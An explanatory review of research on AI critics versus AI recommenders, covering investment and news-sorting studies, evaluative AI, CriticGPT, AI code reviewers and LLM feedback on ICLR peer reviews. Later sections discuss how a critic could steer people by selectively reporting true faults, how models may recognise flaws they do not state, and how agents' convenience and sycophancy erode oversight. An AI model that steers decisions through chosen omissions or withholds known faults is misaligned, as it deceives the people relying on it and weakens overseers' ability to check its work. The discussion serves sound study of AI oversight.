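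Some of this disappointment probably came from the ban on recommending particular funds. A critic doesn't need such a ban. The American antibiotic prompt, for example, names a standard drug. The experiment changed both who drafted first and how specific the advice was, so it can't separate the two effects.

Several participants felt more in control with ExtendAI. One said that it "kind of supports how I'm thinking", while another admitted to following RecommendAI "without thinking too much about it". But one man thought he had probably reflected more with RecommendAI, and another found its recommendations more work because he wanted to check each one.

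Writing a plan first also gave people something to defend. One participant realised afterwards that he had been "looking for sentences confirming my strategy". Participants who had already worked out a detailed plan reported little benefit from the comments, less than those who were still making up their minds. This suggests asking for a critique early, but an early plan may be too rough to criticise usefully, like that of the airline pilot who had decided only to go north.

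Eleven participants preferred RecommendAI and ten preferred ExtendAI. Reicherts and colleagues conclude that users fall into two groups, those who welcome recommendations and those who want to stay as involved as possible. However, 15 of the 21 preferred whichever assistant they used first. That could be chance in such a small group, but it makes the even split weaker evidence for two groups of users.

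### Three roles for the same news stories

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three AI roles on a much simpler task. The researchers asked 140 people to sort 20 short news stories into business, entertainment or politics. People could do this with about 80% accuracy without help. The AI was a text classifier far simpler than current language models. It classified 90% of the stories correctly for half of the groups and 65% for the others, and the researchers told participants which figure applied.

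All participants answered first. The recommender then showed its own category and highlighted the words for and against it. The analyser highlighted the words for and against all three categories and marked two as likely, but did not choose between them. The devil's advocate highlighted only the words against the participant's answer and marked another category to consider.

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 65% of the time |
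|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Highest with the recommender | Highest with the analyser, but significantly better only than the devil's advocate |
| Overreliance | Lower with the devil's advocate than with the analyser | Higher with the recommender than with either other role |
| Underreliance | Lowest with the recommender | Highest with the devil's advocate |

The best role changed with the AI's accuracy, as one would expect. People who follow every recommendation are as accurate as the AI, so in this task their accuracy would have risen from 80% to 90% with the better AI and fallen to 65% with the weaker one. The analyser shows no answer to copy, which limits both the gain and the loss.

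The overreliance results for the better AI are based on little evidence, because that AI was right on 90% of the 20 stories and so wrong on only two. Ma and colleagues also counted every wrong final answer on those two stories as overreliance, even if the person had given the same answer before seeing the AI's output.

The devil's advocate wasn't a fair test of critiquing either, because it objected to every answer, including those the AI agreed with. Since people were right about 80% of the time, around 16 of its 20 objections would have been false alarms. A useful critic stays silent about most sound plans, as AI Consult did when it showed a green tick. The experiment does show that constant objections make people doubt good answers. Participants also disliked the experience and were reluctant to keep working with the devil's advocate, whichever AI was behind it.

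Ma and colleagues suggested, but did not test, a system that recommends an answer when it is confident and only analyses the options when it is not. This would work only if the AI's confidence were a good guide to its accuracy. It was not for the language models that misread dental X-rays after being given a false specialist opinion.

### The argument for evaluative AI

The analyser resembles a design that the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, had already proposed under the name "evaluative AI". (He is not the Miller who wrote ATTENDING.) He introduces it with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what they think is the right decision, even when they are not confident, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, and will do the same for any alternative you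 raise, but never gives you an answer. Miller's argument can be set out in five premises:

1. People make good decisions by thinking of several possibilities and looking for evidence for and against each.
2. A tool that recommends one answer draws attention to that answer, and leaves the person with the extra job of working out why the AI chose it.
3. Explaining the recommendation does not solve this, because many people pay little attention to explanations.
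4. A tool that gives evidence about whichever options the person is considering supports the way people already reason, and lets them control which options to examine.
5. Since the tool recommends nothing, people have no recommendation to follow blindly or reject unfairly.

Miller concludes that evaluative AI should reduce both overreliance and underreliance. He limits the proposal to fairly important decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options.

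The premise about how people reason is well supported for experts. Miller draws on research by Gary Klein and colleagues, who found that experienced decision-makers use intuition to pick out a few likely options and then check them one by one. It is less clear that novices do this.

The premise about explanations is also a problem for Miller's own proposal, because people who skim an explanation may skim a list of evidence too. The last premise is too strong. If a screen shows five points for one diagnosis and one for another, most users will know which diagnosis the program ranks higher, and they may follow it without thinking further.

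The most serious objection is that the right option may never occur to the person. A doctor who doesn't think of a blood clot in the lung will not ask for the evidence on it, and Prudence would discuss only the wrong diagnoses. Miller partly allows for this, since an evaluative tool may help people narrow the options to a manageable set. But whoever chooses that set makes part of the decision. For example, when the military planning program Weasel left some of the enemy's possible arrangements off its list, several planners left them out too.

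Ma and colleagues' experiment could not test this objection, because the screen always listed all three categories. Medical tools with a fixed list of diagnoses also save the user from having to remember each one, but they don't help with a condition that isn't on the list. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), for example, describes a program that shows which features of a skin image count for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

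Zhang and colleagues, who tested continuous hints with airline pilots, describe another way to widen a person's search: a program that directs pathologists to areas of a tissue sample that may contain a tumour, without showing how it classified them. Its designers set it to miss as few tumours as possible, so a pathologist who finds nothing in those areas can be fairly sure that the rest of the sample is clear. The pathologist still makes the diagnosis, but will probably not see anything the program fails to mark.

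### Tests of support without a recommendation

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a form of evaluative AI that uses a measure called the weight of evidence. To find the weight of a symptom, for example, one divides the chance of seeing it if the patient has the disease by the chance of seeing it if the patient doesn't, and takes the logarithm. A positive weight supports the diagnosis and a negative weight counts against it.

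Suppose a symptom is three times as likely with the disease as without it, and a normal test result is half as likely. If the two findings are otherwise unrelated, they multiply the odds of the disease by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. On the logarithmic scale, the program can add the weights and show how much each finding contributes.

People who used this version made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than people who received recommendations, but underreliance rose slightly. Miller's argument predicts the result for overreliance but not the one for underreliance.

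With these weights, evaluative AI can come close to a proposing design. A program that can total the evidence for each option can also rank the options, so it has a hidden answer, much as the critiquing version of ONCOCIN had a hidden treatment plan. A user could work out the ranking by adding up the weights.

According to Zhang and colleagues, withholding an answer helps because it encourages people to reason forward, from the facts to a decision, whereas a recommendation encourages them to look for facts that would justify it, which is backward reasoning. This explanation fits the lower overreliance among pilots who received hints. The pilots also accepted hints more readily than recommendations, and their comments suggested that they mainly wanted help gathering information quickly. Providing that help is a more modest role than critic or adviser, and it suits people who already know how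 to make the decision.

### People looking for faults in the AI's plan

AI systems that carry out long tasks often show the user a plan and ask for approval before they start, so the person critiques a plan the AI has proposed. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts that make people stop and think help them find faults in such plans.

The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing a long set of product reviews. For each task, participants saw a plan and a finished draft, both by GPT-4o. The researchers had planted a fault in three of the five plans: a wrong step, a missing step, or unnecessary steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered the prompt, rated the work again and wrote feedback.

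The assumptions prompt asked participants to choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had taken for granted. The what-if prompt asked them to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both prompts, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

Participants accepted faulty plans least often with the assumptions prompt and most often with the what-if prompt. The paper reports this difference as a Cramér's V (a measure of how strongly two variables are related) of 0.19, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points if people accepted between 20% and 80% of the faulty plans overall. But none of the prompted groups differed significantly from the group without a prompt. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for choosing the assumptions prompt over the what-if prompt than for using a prompt at all.

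A second analysis in the paper seems to contradict this result. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for the group without a prompt and 58% for the what-if group, which reverses the order in the unadjusted results. It also shows people as more accurate on the faulty plans, while the unadjusted results show them as less accurate. The analysis most likely counted errors as correct answers, in which case it would support the assumptions prompt. The paper doesn't say this, however, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

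There is also some doubt about why the assumptions prompt worked better. GPT-4o had written multiple-choice answers for it that suggested what each step might take for granted, whereas the what-if prompt used a standard template with no such hints. People may have found more faults because of the hints rather than because looking for assumptions is a better way to think.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the prompt can help. One person skimmed a draft and didn't know where to begin checking it. After reading the prompt's question about assumptions, this person went back to the plan and noticed that one step relied on information missing from the source material. Others who had started with the draft looked at steps they had skipped.

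### Time, effort and liking

Critiquing designs generally require more work from people before they get any help. Participants took about nine minutes longer with ExtendAI than with RecommendAI, and spent most of that time writing out their reasons. Some found this annoying, and some struggled to put their strategy into words. Miller describes an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on cognitive forcing, which means making people stop and think, for instance by having them answer before they see the AI's recommendation. Cognitive forcing slightly reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve performance, and participants liked it least. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that evaluative AI also takes more effort and that people may prefer simple recommendations.

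The extra work needed to get a critique depends largely on whether people would have written the plan anyway. A clinician at Penda already has to keep a medical record, and AI Consult can comment on it without further input. An investor who normally just buys a fund has to write an explanation solely for the critic. Participants in the investment study suggested ways to reduce this work, such as entering trial trades on the screen and adding one line of reasoning for each. Spending nine minutes may also be reasonable for a ten-year investment, though not for a clinician who sees five or six patients an hour.

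Recommendations take effort too, since people have to compare them with their own judgement. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines this effort in a series of personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision, while the other used an AI that they knew advised selectively. The advice was always sound, and the researchers chose at random when to withhold it.

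Among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance, those with the selective AI accepted more of the advice they received. Those who received constant advice became less willing to accept it over successive decisions, although its quality never fell. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's view against one's own. People who thought they knew little about finance tended to accept less advice from the selective AI.

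The experiment changed how often the AI spoke, not whether it recommended or critiqued. Still, it suggests that a critic that comments only when it has reason to would suit confident experts better than one that comments on everything. Less confident users may find its silence unhelpful, particularly if they can't tell whether it means approval.

### Felt control and measured independence

People can feel in control of a decision without being independent of the AI. Interviews and questionnaires record whether people feel in control, but testing independence requires observing their behaviour, such as whether they keep a right answer when the AI is wrong or still decide well when it is unavailable.

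The evidence from the investment study is mostly about how much control participants felt they had. Reicherts and colleagues asked participants to mark on a slider how far they or the AI had made the decision, but the paper does not report the answers. Its closest measures of independence are based on trades. With RecommendAI, 45% of trades followed one of its suggestions, and with ExtendAI, 23% of trades were not in the participant's original plan. These percentages are not directly comparable, because participants might have bought some of the recommended funds anyway and might have changed some of their plans without ExtendAI's comments.

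People sometimes feel more in control when they also depend less on the AI. When the AI in the news experiment was right only 65% of the time, people felt most free to decide in their own way with the analyser, and they relied on the AI's errors less than with the recommender. But people don't always know what helps them. Ghosh and colleagues' participants found the two prompts together more helpful than either alone, yet the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. Reicherts and colleagues think ExtendAI's comments improved decisions so subtly that people didn't notice the help, and an assistant like that may struggle to attract users.

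Agreement can be especially misleading. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without ever assessing its advice. Some participants took ExtendAI's comments as reassurance, and one worried that this would make her overconfident. If it did, she would still feel in control of her own plan, but the comments would have made her less likely to question it.

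Resisting the AI is not enough to show independence either, because someone who ignores all advice never follows a wrong answer but also misses every useful correction. The devil's advocate, for example, made people less likely to share the weaker AI's errors but more likely to end up wrong when the AI was right.

### Convenience and the ability to oversee AI

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the convenience of AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little human involvement, can weaken human oversight. Overseeing an agent takes knowledge of the task, sustained attention and a willingness to doubt what it reports. Like Ibrahim and colleagues, they warn that people can lose such abilities by handing over too much of the work.

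The argument extends an observation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, yet they may have to take over in the situations the system can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests, much as doctors stop reading alerts. They also cite studies in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. If developers train models on users' approval, errors those users missed could shape the next version.

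This position paper draws on studies of many different systems and does not compare critiquing with proposing. Its evidence that people lose skills is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. The investment, news and writing experiments did not test people again after taking the AI away, so they can't show whether drafting a plan preserves the skills needed for oversight.

The argument is a reason to accept some of the effort that users dislike. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important points, training, rotating the people who supervise agents, and regular practice at the work itself. It would defeat the purpose of an agent that takes hundreds of steps if people had to draft every plan themselves. But they could draft the overall approach, or write down what they expect before a consequential step, and then compare it with the agent's proposal.

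## Language models as critics of code and of peer reviews

Ghosh and colleagues used prompts to help people find faults in an AI's plans. AI developers have also tried using a second model to point out the faults. This is especially useful to them because they train language models on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the paid reviewers who give the ratings keep missing some kind of mistake, training can reward answers that contain it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives two examples of tasks where people can miss mistakes, finding every bug in a large program and finding every factual error in a long essay.

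A critic can help because a specific objection is usually easier to check than the whole work. A reviewer looking for a wrong date in an essay may have to check every one, but if a critic says a particular date is wrong, the reviewer only has to check that date. Some objections are harder to check. If a critic says a summary leaves out something important, the reviewer may have to read much of the original to see whether it does.

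OpenAI published studies of such critics in 2022 and 2024. It built both critics to judge an AI's work, not a person's plan, and the people who used them had not written that work. The studies are therefore evidence about how well models find faults and how people use their comments, but not about the benefits of people drafting a plan first.

### Self-critiquing models in 2022

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries that each covered one topic in a longer text, such as the setting of a story. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that it should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game.

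The researchers asked contractors to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some contractors worked alone, while others saw up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt with a click. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot. The people who planted the flaws later checked whether the contractors had found them and judged whether the contractors' other criticisms were valid.

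| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms that the author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Found some fault in the model's own summaries | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's own summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The critic helped people find more faults without lowering the share of valid criticisms, so they were not simply accepting whatever the model wrote. Even with help, they missed the planted flaw more than half the time. Most of their criticisms came from the model, and they edited only 15% of those they adopted.

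Many of the extra criticisms were minor. The task was fairly easy, since people could evaluate a summary in about ten minutes without help. Saunders and colleagues therefore present the results as a proof of concept for tasks that are harder for people to judge.

### CriticGPT in 2024

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to criticise code written by ChatGPT.

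Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and described the bug as if they had found it in a review. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, and could easily tell which ones had caught the bug because they knew where it was. To keep the bugs difficult, the researchers also asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The researchers then used RLHF to train CriticGPT to write critiques that contractors would rate highly.

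In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open files only in a directory called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's full path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a directory with a similar name would also pass the check, so an attacker could get around the restriction, and it suggested a safer function. But CriticGPT also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else.

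The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent about fifty minutes on each critique. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

The advantage over people working alone was smaller on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself than on inserted bugs. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of a person working alone in 63% of comparisons, and preferred those of a person with CriticGPT in 60%. The inserted bugs favoured CriticGPT because they resembled the ones in its training, while the natural mistakes favoured people because a person had already found each one.

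OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) says that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The figure is how often a second person preferred the critique written with CriticGPT's help, not how many bugs anyone caught.

People with CriticGPT wrote much more thorough critiques than people alone, but they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself. The people helped mainly by removing false alarms. People alone invented the fewest problems and raised the fewest nitpicks (small, unhelpful complaints), followed by people with CriticGPT, CriticGPT alone, and then ChatGPT. The paper plots these rates without giving figures, but McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT's as "still quite high".

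The set-up may explain why people added so little. Contractors with CriticGPT started from its comments, which the researchers had already filled in, instead of writing their own critique and then comparing the two. They could keep, edit or delete these comments or add new ones. They often deleted comments but seldom added any. In effect, CriticGPT proposed a critique. People who start from a finished list may not look hard for what it omits, as the military planners' experience with Weasel suggests.

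McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor read both the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second contractors who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The critic clearly picked out some bad answers, but because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to, the comparison exaggerates how much reading a critique helped.

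An early GPT-4 critic made no significant difference when contractors judged solutions to difficult programming problems. The contractors had twenty minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, without running the code. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at each. Current models are far stronger, so this result doesn't indicate what a critic can do now. It still shows that a critic can be useful on ordinary work but fail on the cases where people most need it.

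### Catching more faults and raising more false alarms

A critic that makes more comments usually catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. Researchers describe this trade-off with precision, the share of a critic's comments that are right, and recall, the share of faults it catches.

Suppose a program has ten bugs. A cautious critic makes six comments, five of them right, so its precision is 83% and its recall 50%. A more thorough critic makes 20 comments, eight of them right, for a precision of 40% and a recall of 80%. It finds three more bugs, but the programmer has to deal with eleven more false alarms.

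For each piece of code, CriticGPT generated 28 possible critiques, and a second model predicted how highly contractors would rate each one. The program added an adjustable bonus for every passage the critique commented on and picked the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which caught more bugs but also contained more invented problems and nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues did not know which bonus size would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole process for each one.

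A later OpenAI team had to choose a balance for engineers at work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, express the value of a comment as

*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

where *p* is the chance that the comment is right, *S* is what a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking it and *F* is the further harm a false alarm does. To take invented figures, suppose that a correct comment saves an hour, checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10 minutes. The comment is then worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If false alarms also make engineers stop reading, so that each really costs an hour, the threshold rises to 54%. And if the fault is a misspelling that would cost only two minutes, the comment isn't worth making even when it is certainly right.

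The best balance between recall and precision therefore depends on the use. Trębacz and colleagues prefer high recall when software checks a model's code during training, because no person has to read the false alarms. For engineers, they accept somewhat lower recall for higher precision, reasoning that people will bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms. Doctors with alert fatigue bypass alerts in much the same way.

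### AI code reviewers in use

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which others review before it takes effect. A pull request is so far only a plan, and its author can still change it. If a person wrote it, an AI that reviews it is a critic in the same sense as ATTENDING.

OpenAI's reviewer can search the rest of a project's code and run programs, whereas CriticGPT saw only a short piece of code. In tests, GPT-5 caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms with this access. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Within the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

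That rate is high compared with the response to many medical critics, perhaps because programmers can often test a comment by running the code. It does not measure the reviewer's precision, since programmers may ignore a correct comment or make a needless change to satisfy a wrong one. It also does not measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied more than 22,000 comments from 16 other AI reviewers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that the tools' effectiveness varied widely. Comments were more likely to lead to changes if they were concise, included code, and came from tools that commented on particular blocks of changed lines instead of a whole file. One whole-file tool produced almost 88% of the comments, so any average across all of them would mostly describe that tool.

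Sun and colleagues also found that comments more often led to changes when a programmer had requested the review. But in trials of prescribing software, unrequested advice generally worked better. The results are compatible because they measure different things. A programmer who asks for a review is probably ready to act on it, so a larger share of the comments lead to changes. An automatic review also reaches programmers who would never have asked, so it could prevent more bugs in total even if they ignore most of its comments.

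Programmers often know things about a project that the AI doesn't. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers attributed wrong AI comments to unwritten knowledge the AI lacked, and 28% to code or documents outside the pull request. Fifty-five percent gave the AI instructions specific to their project or team. HyperCritic had a similar problem with medical records.

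A clean review can also give false reassurance. The open-source disk-management project storaged (2026) had a language model review its code. One of the bugs it found was that the program reported the same error for encrypted drives whatever had gone wrong. But the model seemed to stop after a certain number of issues, and when the developers fixed those and ran it again, it found new ones. By the last run it was finding almost no real bugs, and false alarms and nitpicks seemed to outnumber them.

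Running a critic until it finds nothing new is a sensible way to catch more faults, but it can't reveal the kinds the model always misses. Trębacz and colleagues call overreliance "a serious risk" because teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee. They report fewer cases in which approved code later needed a bug fix, but give no figures.

### When an AI writes the code as well

Models now often write pull requests, while engineers direct them and review the results. In this arrangement, the AI is the proposer. Adding an AI reviewer gives the engineer a second opinion, but the engineer is still working from the model's draft instead of their own.

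A human reviewer can also criticise the code while an AI proposes the repair. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites a Google feature that proposes edits to resolve review comments, and programmers used its edits to address 7.5% of all such comments.

An AI reviewer may be weaker on AI-written code, particularly if the same model wrote it. OpenAI's reviewer and its code-writing system, Codex, run on the same model. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on bugs that people had confirmed. It caught a larger share of the bugs in human-written code, and its recall on AI-written code fell faster when they gave it less computing time.

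They considered the reviewer "similarly effective" on both kinds of code and took this as a sign that AI authorship had not greatly weakened oversight. But the share of comments that lead to changes is a poor test of this. If a reviewer missed the most serious bugs in its own model's code and caught only the ordinary ones, engineers could still act on half of its comments. The test with known bugs counts misses, but only of bugs someone had already found.

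### Comments on human reviewers' drafts at ICLR 2025

Unlike OpenAI's studies of critics, a large experiment in scientific peer review tested comments on people's own work. When researchers submit a paper to a conference, other researchers write reviews to help the organisers decide whether to accept it. Authors often complain that these reviews are vague. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI critic of reviews at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference.

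About an hour after a reviewer submitted a draft, the system could post comments visible only to the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs. The comments identified vague criticisms that needed more detail, passages that might already answer a reviewer's question, and unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed the system not to suggest new ideas for the review. Reviewers could ignore the comments, and the system couldn't edit their reviews.

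The system used five linked copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model. Two wrote comments separately, a third merged them, a fourth removed any that were inaccurate, unclear or petty, and a fifth put the rest in a standard format. Four automated tests then checked that the comments were constructive, addressed the reviewer, did more than restate the review and had the right format. If the comments failed, the system started again, and after a second failure it posted nothing. None of the tests checked whether a comment was correct, so correctness depended on the earlier steps.

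The experiment covered 44,831 reviews. The researchers randomly selected 22,467 for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Of the other selected reviews, 2,692 needed no comments and 829 had comments that failed the tests.

| | Not selected | Selected for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who revised their review | 9.4% | 26.6% of those who received comments |
| Average words added to the review | 7 | 21 |
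| Average length of authors' replies, in words | 807 | 855 |
| Average length of reviewers' answers to authors, in words | 110 | 116 |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The comments clearly led more reviewers to revise. Even if none of the selected reviewers who received no comments had revised, 22% of the whole selected group would still have done so. Those who revised after receiving comments added an average of 80 words. Thakkar and colleagues estimate that reviewers adopted 12,222 suggestions, fewer than a fifth of those they received.

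How much the reviews improved is less certain. Two AI researchers compared old and new versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89% of 100 cases. But these cases all came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the comments they received. The revised reviews were also usually longer, and the paper cites earlier work in which length biased people's judgments of reviews.

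Any effect on decisions was small. Average changes in reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did acceptance rates between papers that had at least one review selected and papers that had none. A rough calculation from the numbers of papers puts the effect on acceptance rates between a fall of 0.3 percentage points and a rise of 3.3. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a rise of three points, which would matter to a few hundred authors.

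Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson (2025), in *The AI Review Lottery*, found that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and acceptance rates at the previous year's conference. Reviewers in that study chose how to use AI, and some may have had it draft the review. The contrast would fit the idea that a critic leaves more of the judgement to the person, but the two studies differ in too many ways to establish it.

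### Can a critic steer the person?

Some people might prefer critics for safety reasons as well as accuracy. An AI that proposes a plan can put a flaw in it, either by mistake or because training gave it goals its developers did not intend. The flaw then takes effect unless someone notices it. A critic can only object to the person's plan, and the person can check each objection. On this argument, the worst a bad critic can do is waste the person's time and leave existing faults in place.

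Real critics often have more influence than this, because they suggest repairs. CriticGPT recommended a particular function to replace the unsafe one. At ICLR, a reviewer complained that a paper dealt too little with certain visual tasks. The system offered two example questions for the authors, and the reviewer copied both word for word into the review. The system was not supposed to add ideas, but the authors still received part of its text under the reviewer's name. Designers could forbid suggestions. Reicherts and colleagues partly did so with their investment assistant, but some users then found its comments less helpful.

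Even a critic that makes no suggestions can steer people by choosing which faults to mention. Suppose a manager plans to buy from one supplier and keeps another in reserve. Each has five real drawbacks, but the critic mentions four of the first supplier's and only one of the second's. The manager checks all five comments, finds them true, and switches suppliers. The critic's precision is 100%, so someone could detect the imbalance only by looking for the drawbacks it left out.

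A critic can steer a person further if the person keeps revising. Most plans have some real fault, so the critic could keep raising true objections until the person arrived at the plan it favoured, and then stop. A differential critic, which compares the person's plan with its own solution, can have this effect without any intent to steer.

The safety argument is still partly right. A critic that makes no suggestions can choose only among plans the person thinks of, whereas an AI that proposes plans can introduce one nobody had considered. The person also has reasons for the first draft, and can ask whether the alternative has similar faults. But the critic can still influence the plan, especially if the person takes its silence as approval.

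AI critics already report some kinds of fault and omit others, and their users may not notice. One version of CriticGPT learned to omit many kinds of error that were rare among the bugs contractors had inserted for training. The ICLR system seldom pointed out that a reviewer had misunderstood a paper, because the researchers required it to be certain and to quote the relevant passage. Most of its comments instead asked for more detail, so it could help a reviewer make a mistaken criticism more specific. Nobody intended to mislead users in either case, but the omissions still affected which faults users corrected.

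In the ICLR results, the comments did not appear to push scores up or down on average. This is mildly reassuring, but the system never saw the scores and was not told to favour any paper. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give some people true comments chosen to favour one option, give others true comments chosen to favour another, and compare their final decisions.

### Faults that a model recognises but does not state

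A related worry is that a model might detect a fault and fail to report it. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure this by comparing two ways of using the same model to choose the better of two answers. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower estimate. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and they kept the one with the less serious valid criticism. People judged how serious the criticisms of summaries were, while a program checked whether criticisms were valid for artificial tasks such as addition.

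If choosing answers by the model's estimates works better than choosing them by its critiques, the estimates contain information about flaws that the critiques leave out. The estimates worked better for summaries, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. They also worked better for a logic puzzle in which the model had to make a set of statements true together, but the critiques worked better for addition problems and reading comprehension.

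The critiques had an advantage in this comparison, because a person or program discarded the invalid ones while nobody corrected the estimates. This makes the gap for summaries more striking, but the gap doesn't show that the model was hiding particular faults. Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might have predicted a flaw without finding one, by recognising the style of a contractor who often made mistakes. OpenAI therefore described these as problems that models "can't or don't articulate", which leaves the cause open.

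The cause may matter less than the result to a person who relies on a critic. Even a vague suspicion that an answer is wrong would be useful, and software could display the model's estimate of the chance of a flaw beside its critique. An answer with a high estimate but no stated fault would then deserve a closer look.

Estimating whether code has a bug can't replace critiquing it. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to judge whether someone had tampered with code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers concluded that such a model was not a good enough measure of what a critic could have reported, and left open how far that differs from what critics do report.
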